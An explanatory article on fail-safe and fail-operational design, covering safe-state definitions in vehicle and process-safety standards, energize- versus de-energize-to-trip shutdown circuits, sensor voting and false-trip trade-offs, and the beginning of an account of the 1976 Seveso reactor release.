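# When stopping is not the safe state: fail-safe and fail-operational design

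## Safe states and the ways a system can fail

A fail-safe machine stops doing its job and goes into a harmless state when part of it breaks. The railway semaphore signal is the usual example. A cable pulls the arm up to let a train pass, and if the cable snaps, gravity drops the arm back to "stop". Trains are delayed, but nobody is hurt. An aircraft in flight has no harmless state to go into. If its flight controls shut down, it keeps moving at several hundred kilometres an hour with nothing steering it. Its controls therefore have to be fail-operational, which means they keep working when parts of them break.

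Many machines are more like the aircraft than the signal. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown. A half-finished chemical batch may keep reacting. A patient can depend on a heart pump from minute to minute, and a power station that disconnects to avoid damage removes supply that the rest of the grid needs. AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, present a similar difficulty, because stopping one between steps can leave the job in a worse state than finishing it would have. Switching a system off is a good rule only if the system is safe when off, so it helps to define "safe" exactly.

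### What a safe state is, and what it is a state of

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines a safe state as an "operating mode, in case of a failure," in which a vehicle system carries no unreasonable level of risk. FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, lists this definition as the current consensus. IEC 61508, a more general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic safety systems of all kinds. A draft of its vocabulary, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". The EUC, or "equipment under control", is the machinery or plant itself, and safety means freedom from unacceptable risk.

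Neither definition requires zero risk. Both standards define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and people accept risk below some threshold. ISO 26262 counts only injury to people as harm, while the IEC draft also includes injury that reaches people indirectly, through damage to property or the environment.

Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, define a safe state more briefly, as a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". They drop "in case of a failure" because a car should also be in a safe state when nothing is wrong with it, and "operating mode" because they find the ISO definition and examples of that term inconclusive.

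The shorter wording does not specify which system has to be in the safe state. Hermann Kopetz, who writes on computers that must respond within fixed times, holds that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer controlling it, and Stolte and colleagues cite him for the point. A flight computer that has switched itself off is harmless, but it leaves the aircraft in a dangerous state.

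Standards differ in how they define the safe state. A terminology guide from Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, compares two of them. The standard for the process industries defines it as a state of the process, while the standard for electric motor drives defines it as a state of the drive. Under the second definition, a drive that has cut the power to its motor has reached a safe state, even if the motor was holding up a load and the load falls because there is no brake.

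Stolte and colleagues say that showing a state is safe often means looking beyond the failed device to neighbouring systems and the larger system around it, since these may have to react for the state to remain safe. One of their examples is a car that pulls over after a fault, because other road users have to adapt to it. From here on, "safe state" means a state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk, judged together with everything that depends on it.

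### Faults, failures and trips

Fault, error and failure have separate meanings in this field, though people use them interchangeably. IEEE's reference page *Failure state* takes the definitions from the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and his colleagues. A fault is the cause of the problem, such as a cracked wire in a speed sensor, and can lie dormant for years. When vibration opens the crack, the controller holds a wrong value for the speed, and that wrong internal state is an error. A failure occurs only when the error reaches the system's output and the system stops delivering the service it should, for example when the brakes do not come on. Engineers can prevent the fault, catch the error while the system runs, or contain the failure so that it does not become a fault in the next system.

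Redundancy is the main tool for the last two. IEC (2003), in its process-industry standard, defines it as the use of multiple elements or systems, identical or different, to perform the same function. A trip is an automatic protective action that shuts equipment down or disconnects it, as a household circuit breaker does. A spurious trip is one that happens when no dangerous condition exists. The standard gives "spurious trip failure" as another name for a "safe failure", which is reasonable as long as the tripped condition is safe.

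### The labels

Engineers sort systems by what they do when a fault occurs. The definitions below are the ones that later sections rely on.

| Label | What the system does on a stated fault | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fail-safe | Gives up its function and goes to a defined safe state | A truck whose spring brakes come on when the air line leaks |
| Fail-silent | Stops producing output, so that it produces no wrong output | A kitchen scale that goes blank when its sensor breaks |
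| Fail-passive | Disengages without a significant upset and leaves control to someone or something else | A lane-keeping system that lets go of the wheel gently, with a chime |
| Fail-degraded (or fail-soft) | Keeps its function at reduced performance and stays safe | A car engine in "limp home" mode |
| Fail-operational | Keeps its function at full required performance and stays safe | A server with two power supplies, each able to carry the whole load |
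| Fail-secure | Keeps protecting an asset | A lock that stays locked when the power goes |

Fail-passive is chiefly an aviation word, where it is one of the grades for automatic landing systems.

Fail-safe and fail-secure electric door locks respond to the same fault in opposite ways. Suppose a fire cuts the power to the lock on a hospital's drug store. A fail-safe lock releases, so anyone inside can get out and firefighters can get in, but the drugs are left unprotected. A fail-secure lock stays locked, which protects the drugs but may trap a pharmacist inside. Both locks go to the condition their designers chose, but the designers had different harms in mind. If injury to people is the only harm that counts, as in ISO 26262, the fail-secure lock is not in a safe state while someone is behind it. A common way around the conflict is to use a lock that stays locked from the corridor side,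 with a mechanical handle that always opens the door from the inside.

### Where the authors disagree

The literature uses these labels less consistently than the table suggests. Stolte and colleagues surveyed publications on vehicle safety and found about twenty on automated driving that use the labels without defining them. Where publications do define them, the definitions often conflict.

"Fail-operational" is the least consistently used of these terms. Some authors use it to mean that the system keeps functioning fully despite the fault. Others mean that it abandons normal operation and keeps just enough working to reach a defined state, which they usually call the safe state. Kopetz requires only a minimal level of service after a failure, which is fail-degraded by the definitions in the table above. A carmaker that orders "fail-operational" steering could therefore get steering that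 lasts for the rest of the journey, or only until the car has reached the hard shoulder.

Sources also define "fail-safe" differently. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses it for a component whose failure leads directly to a safe condition, and adds that the label applies only to a stated kind of failure and situation. Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson refer to the agency's document but use "fail-safe" for a system designed not to fail, and call the ordinary idea "safe fail". Avizienis and his colleagues call a system fail-safe if all its failures are minor. In NASA's usage, a fail-safe system may either end the operation safely after a failure or continue to control it.

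"Fail-passive" has two senses that can be close to opposites. Avizienis and his colleagues use it for a system whose output sticks, which would include an autopilot that freezes with the nose-down command still applied. For pilots, it means that the autopilot disengages without an upset. Stolte and colleagues found one doctoral thesis that explains "fail-silent" on one page as continuing in a degraded mode and ten pages later as discontinued operation. They leave the term out of their own scheme, partly because they doubt that this kind of silence is possible, since a sudden absence of output is itself information when a system normally transmits all the time.

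IEC 61508 went further and avoided the term "fail safe" altogether. Its 1997 draft accepts that the concept may be useful where the ways of failing are well defined and the system is fairly simple, but treats it as inappropriate for the full range of complexity that the standard had to cover. This seems a fair warning, since one can go through the handful of ways a signal arm can break, but that is much harder for a computer with a million lines of code.

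### A scheme for telling them apart

What Stolte and colleagues offer instead is a procedure. Let F be the set of all distinct faults that can occur in a system. A fault combination f is any subset of F: no fault, one fault, or several at once. For each f they ask whether a fault is present, whether the system is in a safe state, whether it still provides its specified function, and how well. A function o(f), the system's operability, takes care of the middle two questions:

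- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its specified function;
- o(f) = 0 if the system is in a safe state and does not provide its function;
- o(f) = −1 otherwise.

A machine that does its job perfectly while posing an unreasonable risk therefore scores −1. Continued function earns nothing by itself.

How well the system performs is a comparison of two quantities. Nominal performance, p_nom, is what one expects of the system when it has no faults. Available performance, p_a(f), is what it can still deliver under the combination f. Every label then follows:

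| Label | Fault present | o(f) | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational | No | 1 | p_a ≥ p_nom |
| Fail-operational | Yes | 1 | p_a ≥ p_nom |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | 1 | p_a < p_nom |
| Fail-safe | Yes | 0 | Function given up |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | −1 | Makes no difference |

Fail-passive has no row of its own, and a fail-passive system can score either 0 or −1. When the lane-keeping system stops steering, it no longer provides its function, so its score depends on whether the result is safe. It scores 0 if the driver is watching the road and −1 if the driver has fallen asleep, although the device behaves the same way in both cases.

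The scheme labels a system only with respect to a particular combination of faults. Car engineers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time. A system that is fail-operational under that assumption has no label yet for two simultaneous faults, and it may well be fail-unsafe for some pairs. Even within the assumed range, a single combination that the designers did not cover is enough to invalidate a label for the whole system. A system with 20 distinct faults has 20 single faults to check, 190 pairs, and over a million combinations in all. Stolte and colleagues call knowing all of them "challenging to say the least", and they concede that it may not be practicable to divide the problems of a real, complex system into separate, countable faults. They had also not tried the scheme in industrial series development. Perhaps its main value is that it requires anyone who calls a system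 fail-safe to name the faults for which this holds.

### Two motors on one steering rack

The worked example is a car with steer-by-wire, in which no mechanical shaft joins the steering wheel to the road wheels. Two electric motors, A and B, push the same steering rack. A control unit receives the desired steering angle, calculates the torque needed, and splits it between the motors, so the total torque on the rack is τ = τ_A + τ_B. The nominal performance of the steering is the range of steering angles and the range of torque that the car needs. The control unit itself is assumed to be fail-operational.

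When motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism forces it into a torque-free condition, τ_A = 0. The motor no longer steers, but it is in a defined and harmless condition, so it is fail-safe for this fault, with o = 0.

Whether the car's steering is fail-operational, fail-degraded or fail-unsafe depends on how much torque motor B can deliver alone. In this illustrative example, the required torque is 100 units in each direction. If B can deliver 100, the steering still meets its nominal performance and is fail-operational. If B can deliver 60, and 60 is enough to drive the car safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B can deliver only 10, and the driver cannot steer through a bend with it, the steering is fail-unsafe, even though motor A did exactly what its designers intended.

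The example also shows how a system's nominal performance can differ from its maximum. The steering needs 100 units, and its two healthy motors can deliver 100 each, so it can tolerate the loss of one. After that loss it has no surplus. The steering is therefore fail-operational for a fault in A alone, but fail-unsafe for a fault in A and B together.

It also matters that motor A goes limp. If it had seized, it would still have stopped, but B would have had to push against it. "Torque-free" is a safe state for A because it leaves B free to work, and you couldn't tell this from testing A alone on a bench.

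### Three questions for any proposed safe state

The definitions suggest some questions to put to anyone who claims that a machine has a safe state.

A safe state may not last for ever. According to a note in the IEC draft of 1997, which the IEC process standard of 2003 repeats almost word for word, in some situations a safe state exists "only so long as" someone or something continuously controls the equipment, and this control may be needed for a short or an indefinite period. A signal arm at "stop" will stay there until somebody mends the cable, but a drone that hovers after losing its radio link is safe only until the battery runs down.

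A safe state that needs continuous control also needs power for the controller, working sensors, and often people who are awake and understand what they are looking at. It may need cooling water or fuel. A safe state can also burden other people, as when a stopped car blocks a lane and requires the attention of every driver who has to get round it. A fault that removes the system's function may also remove the resources its safe state depends on, making that state unavailable when it is needed.

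The last question is whether the system can reach the safe state safely. According to the same IEC note, a plant may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before it reaches the final one. Schneider Electric describes two ways to stop a motor. "Safe torque off" keeps driving power from the motor, which amounts to an uncontrolled stop, while one form of "safe stop 1" first slows the motor within set limits and then removes the torque. The controlled stop is better for a heavy spinning drum, but the drive has to keep working for a while after someone decides to stop it.

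Stolte and colleagues find the same requirement in a second example, an automated car with a separate emergency-stop system. The car as a whole can be fail-safe (o = 0) even if its normal driving software fails dangerously (o = −1), because the emergency system brings the car to a halt in what the standards call a minimal risk condition. To do this, it follows a path that the normal software planned beforehand. The selector that switches the car from one system to the other has to be fail-operational, so a system that is fail-safe as a whole can depend on a part that must not stop.

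Seen this way, even the aircraft has a safe state, which is to be parked on the ground with the engines off. It can stay there indefinitely and consume almost nothing. But reaching that state may take several hours of flight and a landing, and the controls have to work throughout.

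## Shutdown circuits: which way they fail and what a false trip costs

Chemical plants and refineries usually have a safe state and a separate safety system to take them there. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes such a system as a combination of sensors, programmable controllers and actuated devices. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature in a reactor, and the controller, or logic solver, compares the reading with a limit. If the reading is over the limit, the logic solver signals the final element, usually a valve, which moves to stop the feed or release the pressure. A chain that deals with one hazard in this way is called a safety function. It fails if any link fails, for example if the valve has rusted in place.

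All of these parts need energy. Electricity carries the signals, and compressed air or hydraulic oil usually moves the valves, so designers have to decide what happens when that energy is lost. In a de-energize-to-trip design, the circuit is energized while the plant runs, and losing energy causes the shutdown. In a typical valve of this type, air pressure holds the valve open against a spring, which closes it as soon as the pressure is lost. In an energize-to-trip design, the circuit is de-energized during normal operation and needs energy to trip, so a power cut leaves the plant running without protection.

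De-energize-to-trip is by far the more common choice, and process engineers usually mean it when they say "fail-safe". Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis, objects to the word because it describes only what a device does when it loses power, and devices can fail in other ways. He has a point. Foord and Howard's *Energise to trip?* reproduces a table of valve failures in which 60% are "passing", where a closed valve lets fluid through, and another 20% are sticking. The spring that moves a valve to its safe position when power is lost cannot stop a worn valve from leaking and may not free a stuck one.

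### One fault, two results

Suppose a switch on a reactor opens when the reactor gets too hot. In a de-energize-to-trip circuit, current normally flows through the closed switch, and the plant trips when the current stops. If the switch develops a short circuit, current flows even when the switch is open, so the plant keeps running when the reactor overheats. Nobody will notice the fault until the next test or emergency.

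In an energize-to-trip circuit, the switch is normally open and closes when the reactor gets too hot. The same short circuit sends current to the logic solver at once, and the plant shuts down although nothing is wrong with the reactor. The functional safety company exida uses the shorted switch to explain why its reliability software needs different component data for the two designs. The short is a dangerous failure in a de-energize-to-trip circuit but a safe failure in an energize-to-trip circuit.

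| Fault | De-energize-to-trip | Energize-to-trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorted switch | No trip when the plant needs one | False trip |
| Broken wire | False trip | No trip when the plant needs one |
| Loss of power | False trip | No trip when the plant needs one |

De-energize-to-trip is the convention because broken wires and power cuts are more common than shorts. Foord and Howard attribute 80% of failures in relays, which are electrically operated switches, to contacts that stay open, 10% to the coil and 10% to contacts that short. About nine relay failures in ten therefore interrupt the current, which causes a false trip in a de-energize-to-trip circuit, and the tenth is dangerous. In an energize-to-trip circuit, about nine in ten are dangerous unless something else reveals the fault.

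### Letting the pressure out of a hydrocracker

Engineers choose energize-to-trip mainly where the protective action itself does damage. The standard example from oil refining is the hydrocracker, which reacts heavy oil with hydrogen at roughly 800 to 3,000 pounds per square inch (55 to 200 bar) to make diesel and other light fuels. The reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up further. According to Becht's *Reactor Runaways*, an article from an engineering consultancy, a rise of about 8°C doubles the reaction rate with zeolite catalysts. At about 450°C another reaction, thermal cracking, begins and releases 10 to 15 times as much heat. The temperature can then climb by 55 to 170°C a minute.

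The US environmental regulator, EPA (1998), reported on such a runaway at the Tosco refinery in Martinez, California. According to Becht, the reactor's outlet pipe ruptured seven and a half minutes after the high-temperature alarm. The operators never released the pressure. Automatic depressurizing systems have since become standard on hydrocrackers.

Releasing the pressure stops the reaction by removing the hydrogen it needs. The safe position of the release valve is therefore open, and a de-energize-to-trip design would use a spring to open it whenever the air supply failed. Kenexis explains that many designers avoid this because a sudden drop in pressure can damage the reactor. The reactor wall is ordinary steel with a thin lining of expensive corrosion-resistant metal. Under high pressure, hydrogen passes through the lining into the steel. When the pressure drops suddenly, the hydrogen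 comes back out and can peel the lining off the wall. The first release probably won't do this, but repeated false trips eventually will.

Rydberg's *What is required to achieve Safety Integrity Level 2 (SIL-2) rating* reports a 2019 panel at which industry specialists discussed these valves. (SIL 2 is the second of four grades of reliability for safety functions.) Joe Rydberg, of the refining company CITGO, passed on advice that one or two fast releases should not significantly damage the reactor vessel, though a fast release can damage the flare system that burns off the gas.

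A hydrocracker commonly has two release valves, one slow and one fast, and the panel disagreed on which way they should fail. CITGO's slow valve lowers the pressure by 100 pounds per square inch (psi) a minute and opens at 800°F (427°C). Its fast valve lowers the pressure by 300 psi a minute and opens at 825°F (441°C), or when the compressor that circulates the hydrogen stops. Both stay closed if the air supply fails. Christina Haasser of Honeywell UOP, which designs hydrocrackers, said her company's slow valve opens on loss of air and its fast valve stays closed. Max Lawrence of Shell wanted at least one valve to open on loss of air.

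UOP's arrangement looks like the best of these. If the whole plant loses its compressed air, the slow valve opens automatically and releases the reactor's pressure gently, and operators can still use stored air to open the fast valve for a violent release. But the arrangement depends on the slow valve being enough. Rydberg reported that catalysts have become more active, that many runaways the slow valve used to control now need the fast one, and that some refiners are considering two fast valves instead.

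Shutdown circuits are often hybrids. In the design that Kenexis describes, a solenoid valve, which is a small electrically operated valve, controls the flow of air to the release valve. Cutting the current to the solenoid lets in air that opens the release valve, so the electrical part is de-energize-to-trip and the air part is energize-to-trip. A compressor failure would not release the reactor's pressure, but a burnt-out solenoid would, so some designs use two solenoids and open the release valve only if both lose current.

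Engineers face the same decision with the sensors. A thermocouple measures temperature with a pair of joined wires, and if a wire breaks, the instrument shows either the top or the bottom of its scale, depending on how engineers set it up. A reading at the top would look like a runaway and trip the unit. Lars Jorgensen of Haldor Topsoe, another member of Rydberg's panel, said that his company sets the instruments to fail low to reduce spurious trips. A broken thermocouple then cannot detect a hot reactor, so the unit has to rely on the others.

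### Stopping a reaction with an inhibitor

Foord and Howard sketch both designs for a reactor protected in an emergency by an inhibitor, a chemical that stops the reaction. The inhibitor is stored in a vessel connected to the reactor, and opening a valve lets it in. In the de-energize-to-trip version, the valve opens when the power fails, whereas in the energize-to-trip version it stays shut until a powered signal opens it.

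A false injection is expensive because nobody can remove the inhibitor from the batch. It also leaves the reactor without emergency protection until somebody refills the inhibitor vessel. These are good reasons for an energize-to-trip design. But a power cut may also stop the stirrer and the cooling pumps, in which case the reactor loses its cooling and its inhibitor together. If a power cut can start a runaway, an energize-to-trip injection system with no backup power supply is hard to defend.

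Macdonald (2009) points out in *Energize to Trip* that a fire-protection system that floods an offshore platform or a public building every time a wire breaks could be as hazardous as a fire. Aircraft refuelling points have many emergency stop buttons on exposed cables, and frequent breaks in those cables could cause too many false stops. He adds that an energize-to-trip system draws little power while it waits, so its backup batteries last much longer. He would still start with de-energize-to-trip, because it is simpler, and depart from it only for a practical obstacle or a severe cost.

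### What IEC 61511 requires of an energize-to-trip circuit

IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, allows both shutdown circuits that trip when they lose power and circuits that need power to trip. Clause 11.2.11 sets extra requirements for equipment that does not go to the safe state when it loses its energy supply. In the 2003 edition, the clause required the plant to detect a break in the circuit, detect a loss of power, and have a supplemental power supply such as a battery.

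The 2016 edition keeps the two kinds of detection and explicitly requires both to raise an alarm. It also replaces "power" with "utility", which covers compressed air and hydraulic pressure as well as electricity. But it moves the backup supply from the requirements into a note, saying only that it can improve matters. Marszal, who has worked on the standard's US committee since 1994, says on the Kenexis podcast that the committee gave in to users who did not want the requirement, and that the change arguably made the standard a little less safe. Kenexis (2023) still recommends a backup.

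There is a case for the change with large valves. Some are six feet across and need a three-phase motor to open them, and running a second heavy power supply to one is a large job. The case is much weaker for 24-volt signal circuits, where a second supply or a battery costs little.

The usual way to detect a broken wire in a dead circuit is to put a resistor across the open switch so that a small current always flows. This current produces a voltage at the end of the line, perhaps one to three volts, which is too low to count as a trip signal. If the voltage falls to zero, the wire has broken. Leaks are easier to detect in pressurized air lines, because the drop in pressure sets off an alarm. But tubing that is normally unpressurized has no pressure to lose, so a hole there can go unnoticed. Kenexis suggests keeping a slight pressure in this tubing, too low to move the valve, but admits that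 this is very hard to do.

The hydrocracker's fast valve normally has its own bottle of compressed air, with enough for three full strokes. Check valves stop the stored air from flowing back into the failed air main, and a pressure alarm monitors the bottle.

Clause 11.3 of the standard's 2003 edition requires more than an alarm when somebody finds a dangerous fault in a safety function that has no redundancy and acts only on demand. Either the plant goes to a safe state, or staff repair the fault within a set time while other measures reduce the risk by at least as much as the working safety function did. Kenexis points out that if an energize-to-trip function loses the energy that moves its valve, the plant may be unable to use that function to reach the safe state. Operators can shut down a hydrocracker slowly by other means, but some processes don't allow enough time for that.

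The accompanying 2003 guidance, which India republished as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), suggests ways to reduce the danger. Energize-to-trip wiring normally runs separately from the plant's ordinary control wiring, because a technician could otherwise disable the safety function without noticing. Designers may also protect its cable trays against fire, and they should consider giving operators a way to work the valve by hand at its location. Foord and Howard conclude that energize-to-trip "can be made to work", but with more opportunities to get it wrong.

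### Voting

The direction of the trip determines which faults are dangerous. Voting between several sensors or valves can reduce the harm from both dangerous faults and false-trip faults, though a simple pair reduces one and increases the other. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the example of a pipeline with two shutdown valves in a row. Closing either valve stops the flow, so an emergency shutdown fails only if both valves fail to close. But the flow also stops if either valve closes by mistake.

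Engineers call such arrangements "k out of n", or koon, because the function trips when at least k of its n channels signal a trip. The pipeline uses a 1oo2 arrangement, so either channel can trip it. A single hydrocracker can use several voting rules. Jorgensen told Rydberg's panel that one very high temperature reading will typically trip a Topsoe unit, whereas a trip on loss of gas flow requires two of three flow meters to register the loss. Flight computers also use voting, but to keep the controls working.

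The reliability of each arrangement depends on a few quantities:

- λ is the rate at which one channel develops dangerous faults that stay hidden until the next test;
- τ is the time between tests;
- s is the rate at which one channel calls for a trip by mistake;
- r is the time needed to repair a channel after such a mistake;
- β is the share of failures that have a common cause and disable all the channels at once.

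The standard measure of protection is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that the function will not work in a real emergency. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, course material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derives it as follows. The chance that a single channel has failed is zero just after a test and about λτ just before the next one, so the average is λτ/2. A 1oo2 pair is out of order only when both channels have failed. The chance of that at time t is about (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the interval. A 2oo3 group is out of order if both channels in any of its three pairs have failed, so its average is three times as large, or (λτ)².

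These results assume that channels fail independently. In practice, a technician may miscalibrate all the sensors on the same afternoon, or the sensors may share a design fault. The usual correction replaces λ with (1−β)λ for the independent failures and adds βλτ/2 for the shared ones.

A 2oo3 group trips falsely when one channel fails towards a trip and a second does the same before the first is repaired. Any of the three channels can fail first and either of the other two second, so the rate is about 3 × 2 × s²r, where s is the rate of such failures per channel and r is the repair time. Common-cause failures add βs, where β is the fraction of these failures that share a cause.

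| Voting | Trips when | Probability of failure on demand | False trips per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1oo1 | The only channel calls | λτ/2 | s |
| 1oo2 | Either channel calls | [(1−β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2 | (2−β)s |
| 2oo2 | Both channels call | (1−β)λτ + βλτ/2 | 2[(1−β)s]²r + βs |
| 2oo3 | Any two of three call | [(1−β)λτ]² + βλτ/2 | 6[(1−β)s]²r + βs |

The approximations hold when λτ and sr are small. For 1oo2, Lundteigen and Rausand give both 2s and (2−β)s for the false-trip rate. The table uses (2−β)s, which counts a common-cause event as one trip instead of two.

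### A worked example

Suppose each sensor develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years, and technicians test it every year. Each sensor also sends false trip signals at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one in 20 years. A repair takes 8 hours, or 0.00091 of a year. Common causes account for 5% of both kinds of failure. A real emergency occurs once in ten years, and each one the sensors miss leads to an accident. These numbers are illustrative and leave out the logic solver and the valves.

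For 1oo2, the independent part of the PFD is (0.95 × 0.02)²/3 = 0.00012 and the common-cause part is 0.05 × 0.02/2 = 0.0005, for a total of 0.00062. For 2oo3, the independent part is 0.00036 and the total is 0.00086.

| Voting | Probability of failure on demand | Missed emergencies per million years | False trips per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1oo1 | 0.0100 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 1oo2 | 0.00062 | 62 | 0.0975 |
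| 2oo2 | 0.0195 | 1,950 | 0.0025 |
| 2oo3 | 0.00086 | 86 | 0.0025 |

The 1oo2 design misses the fewest emergencies and uses one sensor fewer than 2oo3, but it trips the plant by mistake about once in ten years, compared with about once in 400 years for 2oo3. A plant with 20 such sensor groups would have about two false trips a year with 1oo2 and one in 20 years with 2oo3.

Now suppose that a false trip is not harmless, and that each one has a probability q of causing an accident as bad as a missed emergency. The accidents per million years are then:

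- 62 + 97,500q for 1oo2;
- 86 + 2,500q for 2oo3.

The 1oo2 design is safer than the 2oo3 design when q is below about 2.5 in 10,000, and less safe when q is above that. At q = 1 in 1,000, the 1oo2 design has about 160 accidents per million years and the 2oo3 design has 89. Shutdowns in real emergencies carry the same risk as false trips, but they are almost equally frequent in both designs, so they barely affect the comparison. Once q passes about 2 in 100, the 1oo2 pair is worse than a single sensor, because the second sensor causes more accidents than it prevents.

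The break-even point is proportional to the rate of real emergencies, so false trips matter more in a plant that rarely needs its protection. With an emergency every year instead of every ten years, 2oo3 would be safer only if a false trip had more than a 25 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident. With one emergency a century, the break-even chance would be 0.25 in 10,000.

The break-even point also depends on the model used for common causes, which contribute about four-fifths of the PFD for 1oo2 and nearly all the false trips for 2oo3. The simple model assumes that a common cause always disables every channel. The PDS method, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, also includes causes that disable only some channels, so its common-cause term for 2oo3 is twice that for 1oo2, according to the NTNU material. This correction raises the PFD for 2oo3 to about 0.0014, doubles its false-trip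 rate to 0.005 a year, and moves the break-even point to about 8 in 10,000.

There is also little reason to trust the figure of 5%. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, a paper based on field reports from Norwegian oil and gas, reports that few people outside the nuclear industry had systematically studied how often such failures occur. Lundteigen and Rausand add that the two kinds of failure may need different values of β, because a fault that jams two valve actuators will not also make the valves close by themselves.

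### How often real plants trip, and whether it matters

NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally on a website for nuclear workers, lists 779 scrams, or rapid reactor shutdowns, at US nuclear reactors since 2011, but does not separate out the false trips. Of these scrams, 464 were automatic and operators initiated the other 315. With a little over 90 reactors, this comes to about one scram per reactor every two years. Over the last five years, reactors took 11 days on average to return to full power after a scram. Many of the automatic scrams will have been responses to real faults, so 464 is only an upper limit on the automatic false trips. Even that limit is about 0.3 a year per reactor, well below the two a year from 20 sensor groups with 1oo2 voting.

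Regulators treat frequent scrams as a warning sign. In Taiwan, the Nuclear Safety Commission's *The Thresholds of Performance Indicator* sets the lowest threshold at three unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, or about ten months of running. The US regulator, the NRC, uses similar thresholds to decide when a plant may need more oversight. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reports that the Callaway plant in Missouri moved into a category with extra inspections after three unplanned scrams in 2020, when it also ran for fewer hours than normal.

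According to an NRC notice, some people in the industry objected to including manual scrams in such counts. The objection is understandable, because an operator who knows that pressing the button will count against the plant may wait a little longer before pressing it.

The IEC calls a false trip a "safe failure", but OREDA, a database of equipment failures in the oil and gas industry, classes it as critical because it stops production. Lundteigen and Rausand note this difference and give reasons to count a false trip as a safety problem. Shutting down and restarting puts stress on equipment, and restarting can create new hazards, as in refineries. Frequent false alarms also make people lose confidence in the system, so they may respond slowly to a real alarm or bypass the sensor. The formulas in the table above don't account for this. A false action can also be an accident in itself, as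 when an airbag inflates while someone is driving normally.

Adding sensors will not remove every false trip. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish faults inside the equipment from false demands, in which working equipment responds to the wrong thing. A flame detector, for example, may react to reflected sunlight or a welder's torch. Two-out-of-three voting helps little if all three detectors face the same welder.

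Nuclear risk analysts already treat trips as initiating events, meaning events from which an accident could develop. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Rates* (2023) analyses unplanned reactor trips from 1988 to 2022, and the NRC uses the results in its work on risk.

It is hard to estimate q from such records. None of the 779 US scrams since 2011 led to a damaged reactor core, but at the usual 95% confidence level that is compatible with a risk of up to about 38 in 10,000 per trip. The result of the worked example depends on whether the risk is above or below 2.5 in 10,000, and it would take nearly 12,000 trips without an accident to show that it is below. Designers therefore have to estimate q by analysing what a trip would do to their particular plant. IEC 61511 requires them to estimate the rate of false trips and consider it when they choose a design, but, as Lundteigen and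 Rausand note, it does not specify how.

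## Seveso, 1976: a chemical batch stopped before it was finished

The harm a stop does can depend on when it happens. On Saturday 10 July 1976, workers at the ICMESA chemical factory in Meda, near Milan, shut down a reactor for the weekend partway through a batch. They turned off the heating and the stirrer and went home. Hours later the contents overheated, and a cloud containing dioxin, a very poisonous chemical, drifted from the roof over the neighbouring town of Seveso.

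### The batch

ICMESA belonged to Givaudan, a Swiss fragrance maker that the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche had bought in 1963. The reactor made trichlorophenol, from which Roche produced a disinfectant for medicinal soaps. Loading began at 16:00 on Friday. Cardillo's *ICMESA di Seveso, la cronaca e le cause dell'incidente* lists 2,000 kg of tetrachlorobenzene, 1,100 kg of caustic soda, 3,235 kg of ethylene glycol and 609 kg of xylene. Gustin's *How the study of accident case histories can prevent runaway reaction accidents* (2001) gives 1,000 kg of caustic soda but otherwise almost the same figures.

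Tetrachlorobenzene is a ring of carbon atoms with four chlorine atoms attached. Caustic soda (NaOH) removes one of the four and leaves sodium trichlorophenate, along with salt and water:

C₆H₂Cl₄ + 2 NaOH → C₆H₂Cl₃ONa + NaCl + H₂O

The glycol is a solvent for the caustic soda, and the xylene helps to carry off the water as vapour. Hailwood (2016), in *Seveso*, describes the steps:

1. Heat the mixture to about 150°C until no more water forms.
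2. Raise it slowly to about 170°C to drive off the xylene.
3. Distil off glycol under vacuum.
4. Quench the batch with a large excess of cold water.
5. Add acid, which turns the trichlorophenate into trichlorophenol.

The reaction needs two units of caustic soda for each unit of tetrachlorobenzene, and by Gustin's figures the charge contained 2.7. That left about 260 kg of excess caustic soda in hot glycol, with most of the water gone. In the original patent, the acid was added before the distillation and would have neutralized this excess. ICMESA had reversed the order, according to *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, a summary from the British safety regulator, HSE.

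### Saturday morning

The operating procedure allowed the crew to leave the reactor either with no solvent removed or with the removal complete and the batch quenched. According to Kobayashi and Tamura's *Leakage of toxic substances at a chemical plant*, an entry in a Japanese database of failures, the second option required the crew to recover half of the glycol, add water, and cool the mixture to 50–60°C.

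At 04:45 the crew stopped the distillation and the heating. They had removed about 15% of the glycol, or nearly 500 kg; half would have been about 1,600 kg. At 05:00 they stopped the stirrer and let the reactor return to atmospheric pressure. They did not add water to the batch or run cooling water through the coil around the vessel. Hailwood puts the shutdown at 06:00, the end of the shift, so accounts of the delay before the release vary between six and a half and seven and a half hours. Most accounts give the temperature of the mixture as 158°C.

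It is not clear why the crew stopped there. Gustin writes that the acid step had to wait until Monday and that the crew wanted to keep the mixture warm so it would not crystallize. Marsh (2023), in *Batch Reactor Toxic Material Release*, says the operators thought the reactor would cool by itself. These explanations do not fit together well, but in both the crew expected nothing much to happen. Kobayashi and Tamura point out that the instructions included the procedure for stopping but not the reasons for it, and suspect that this made the instructions easier to disregard.

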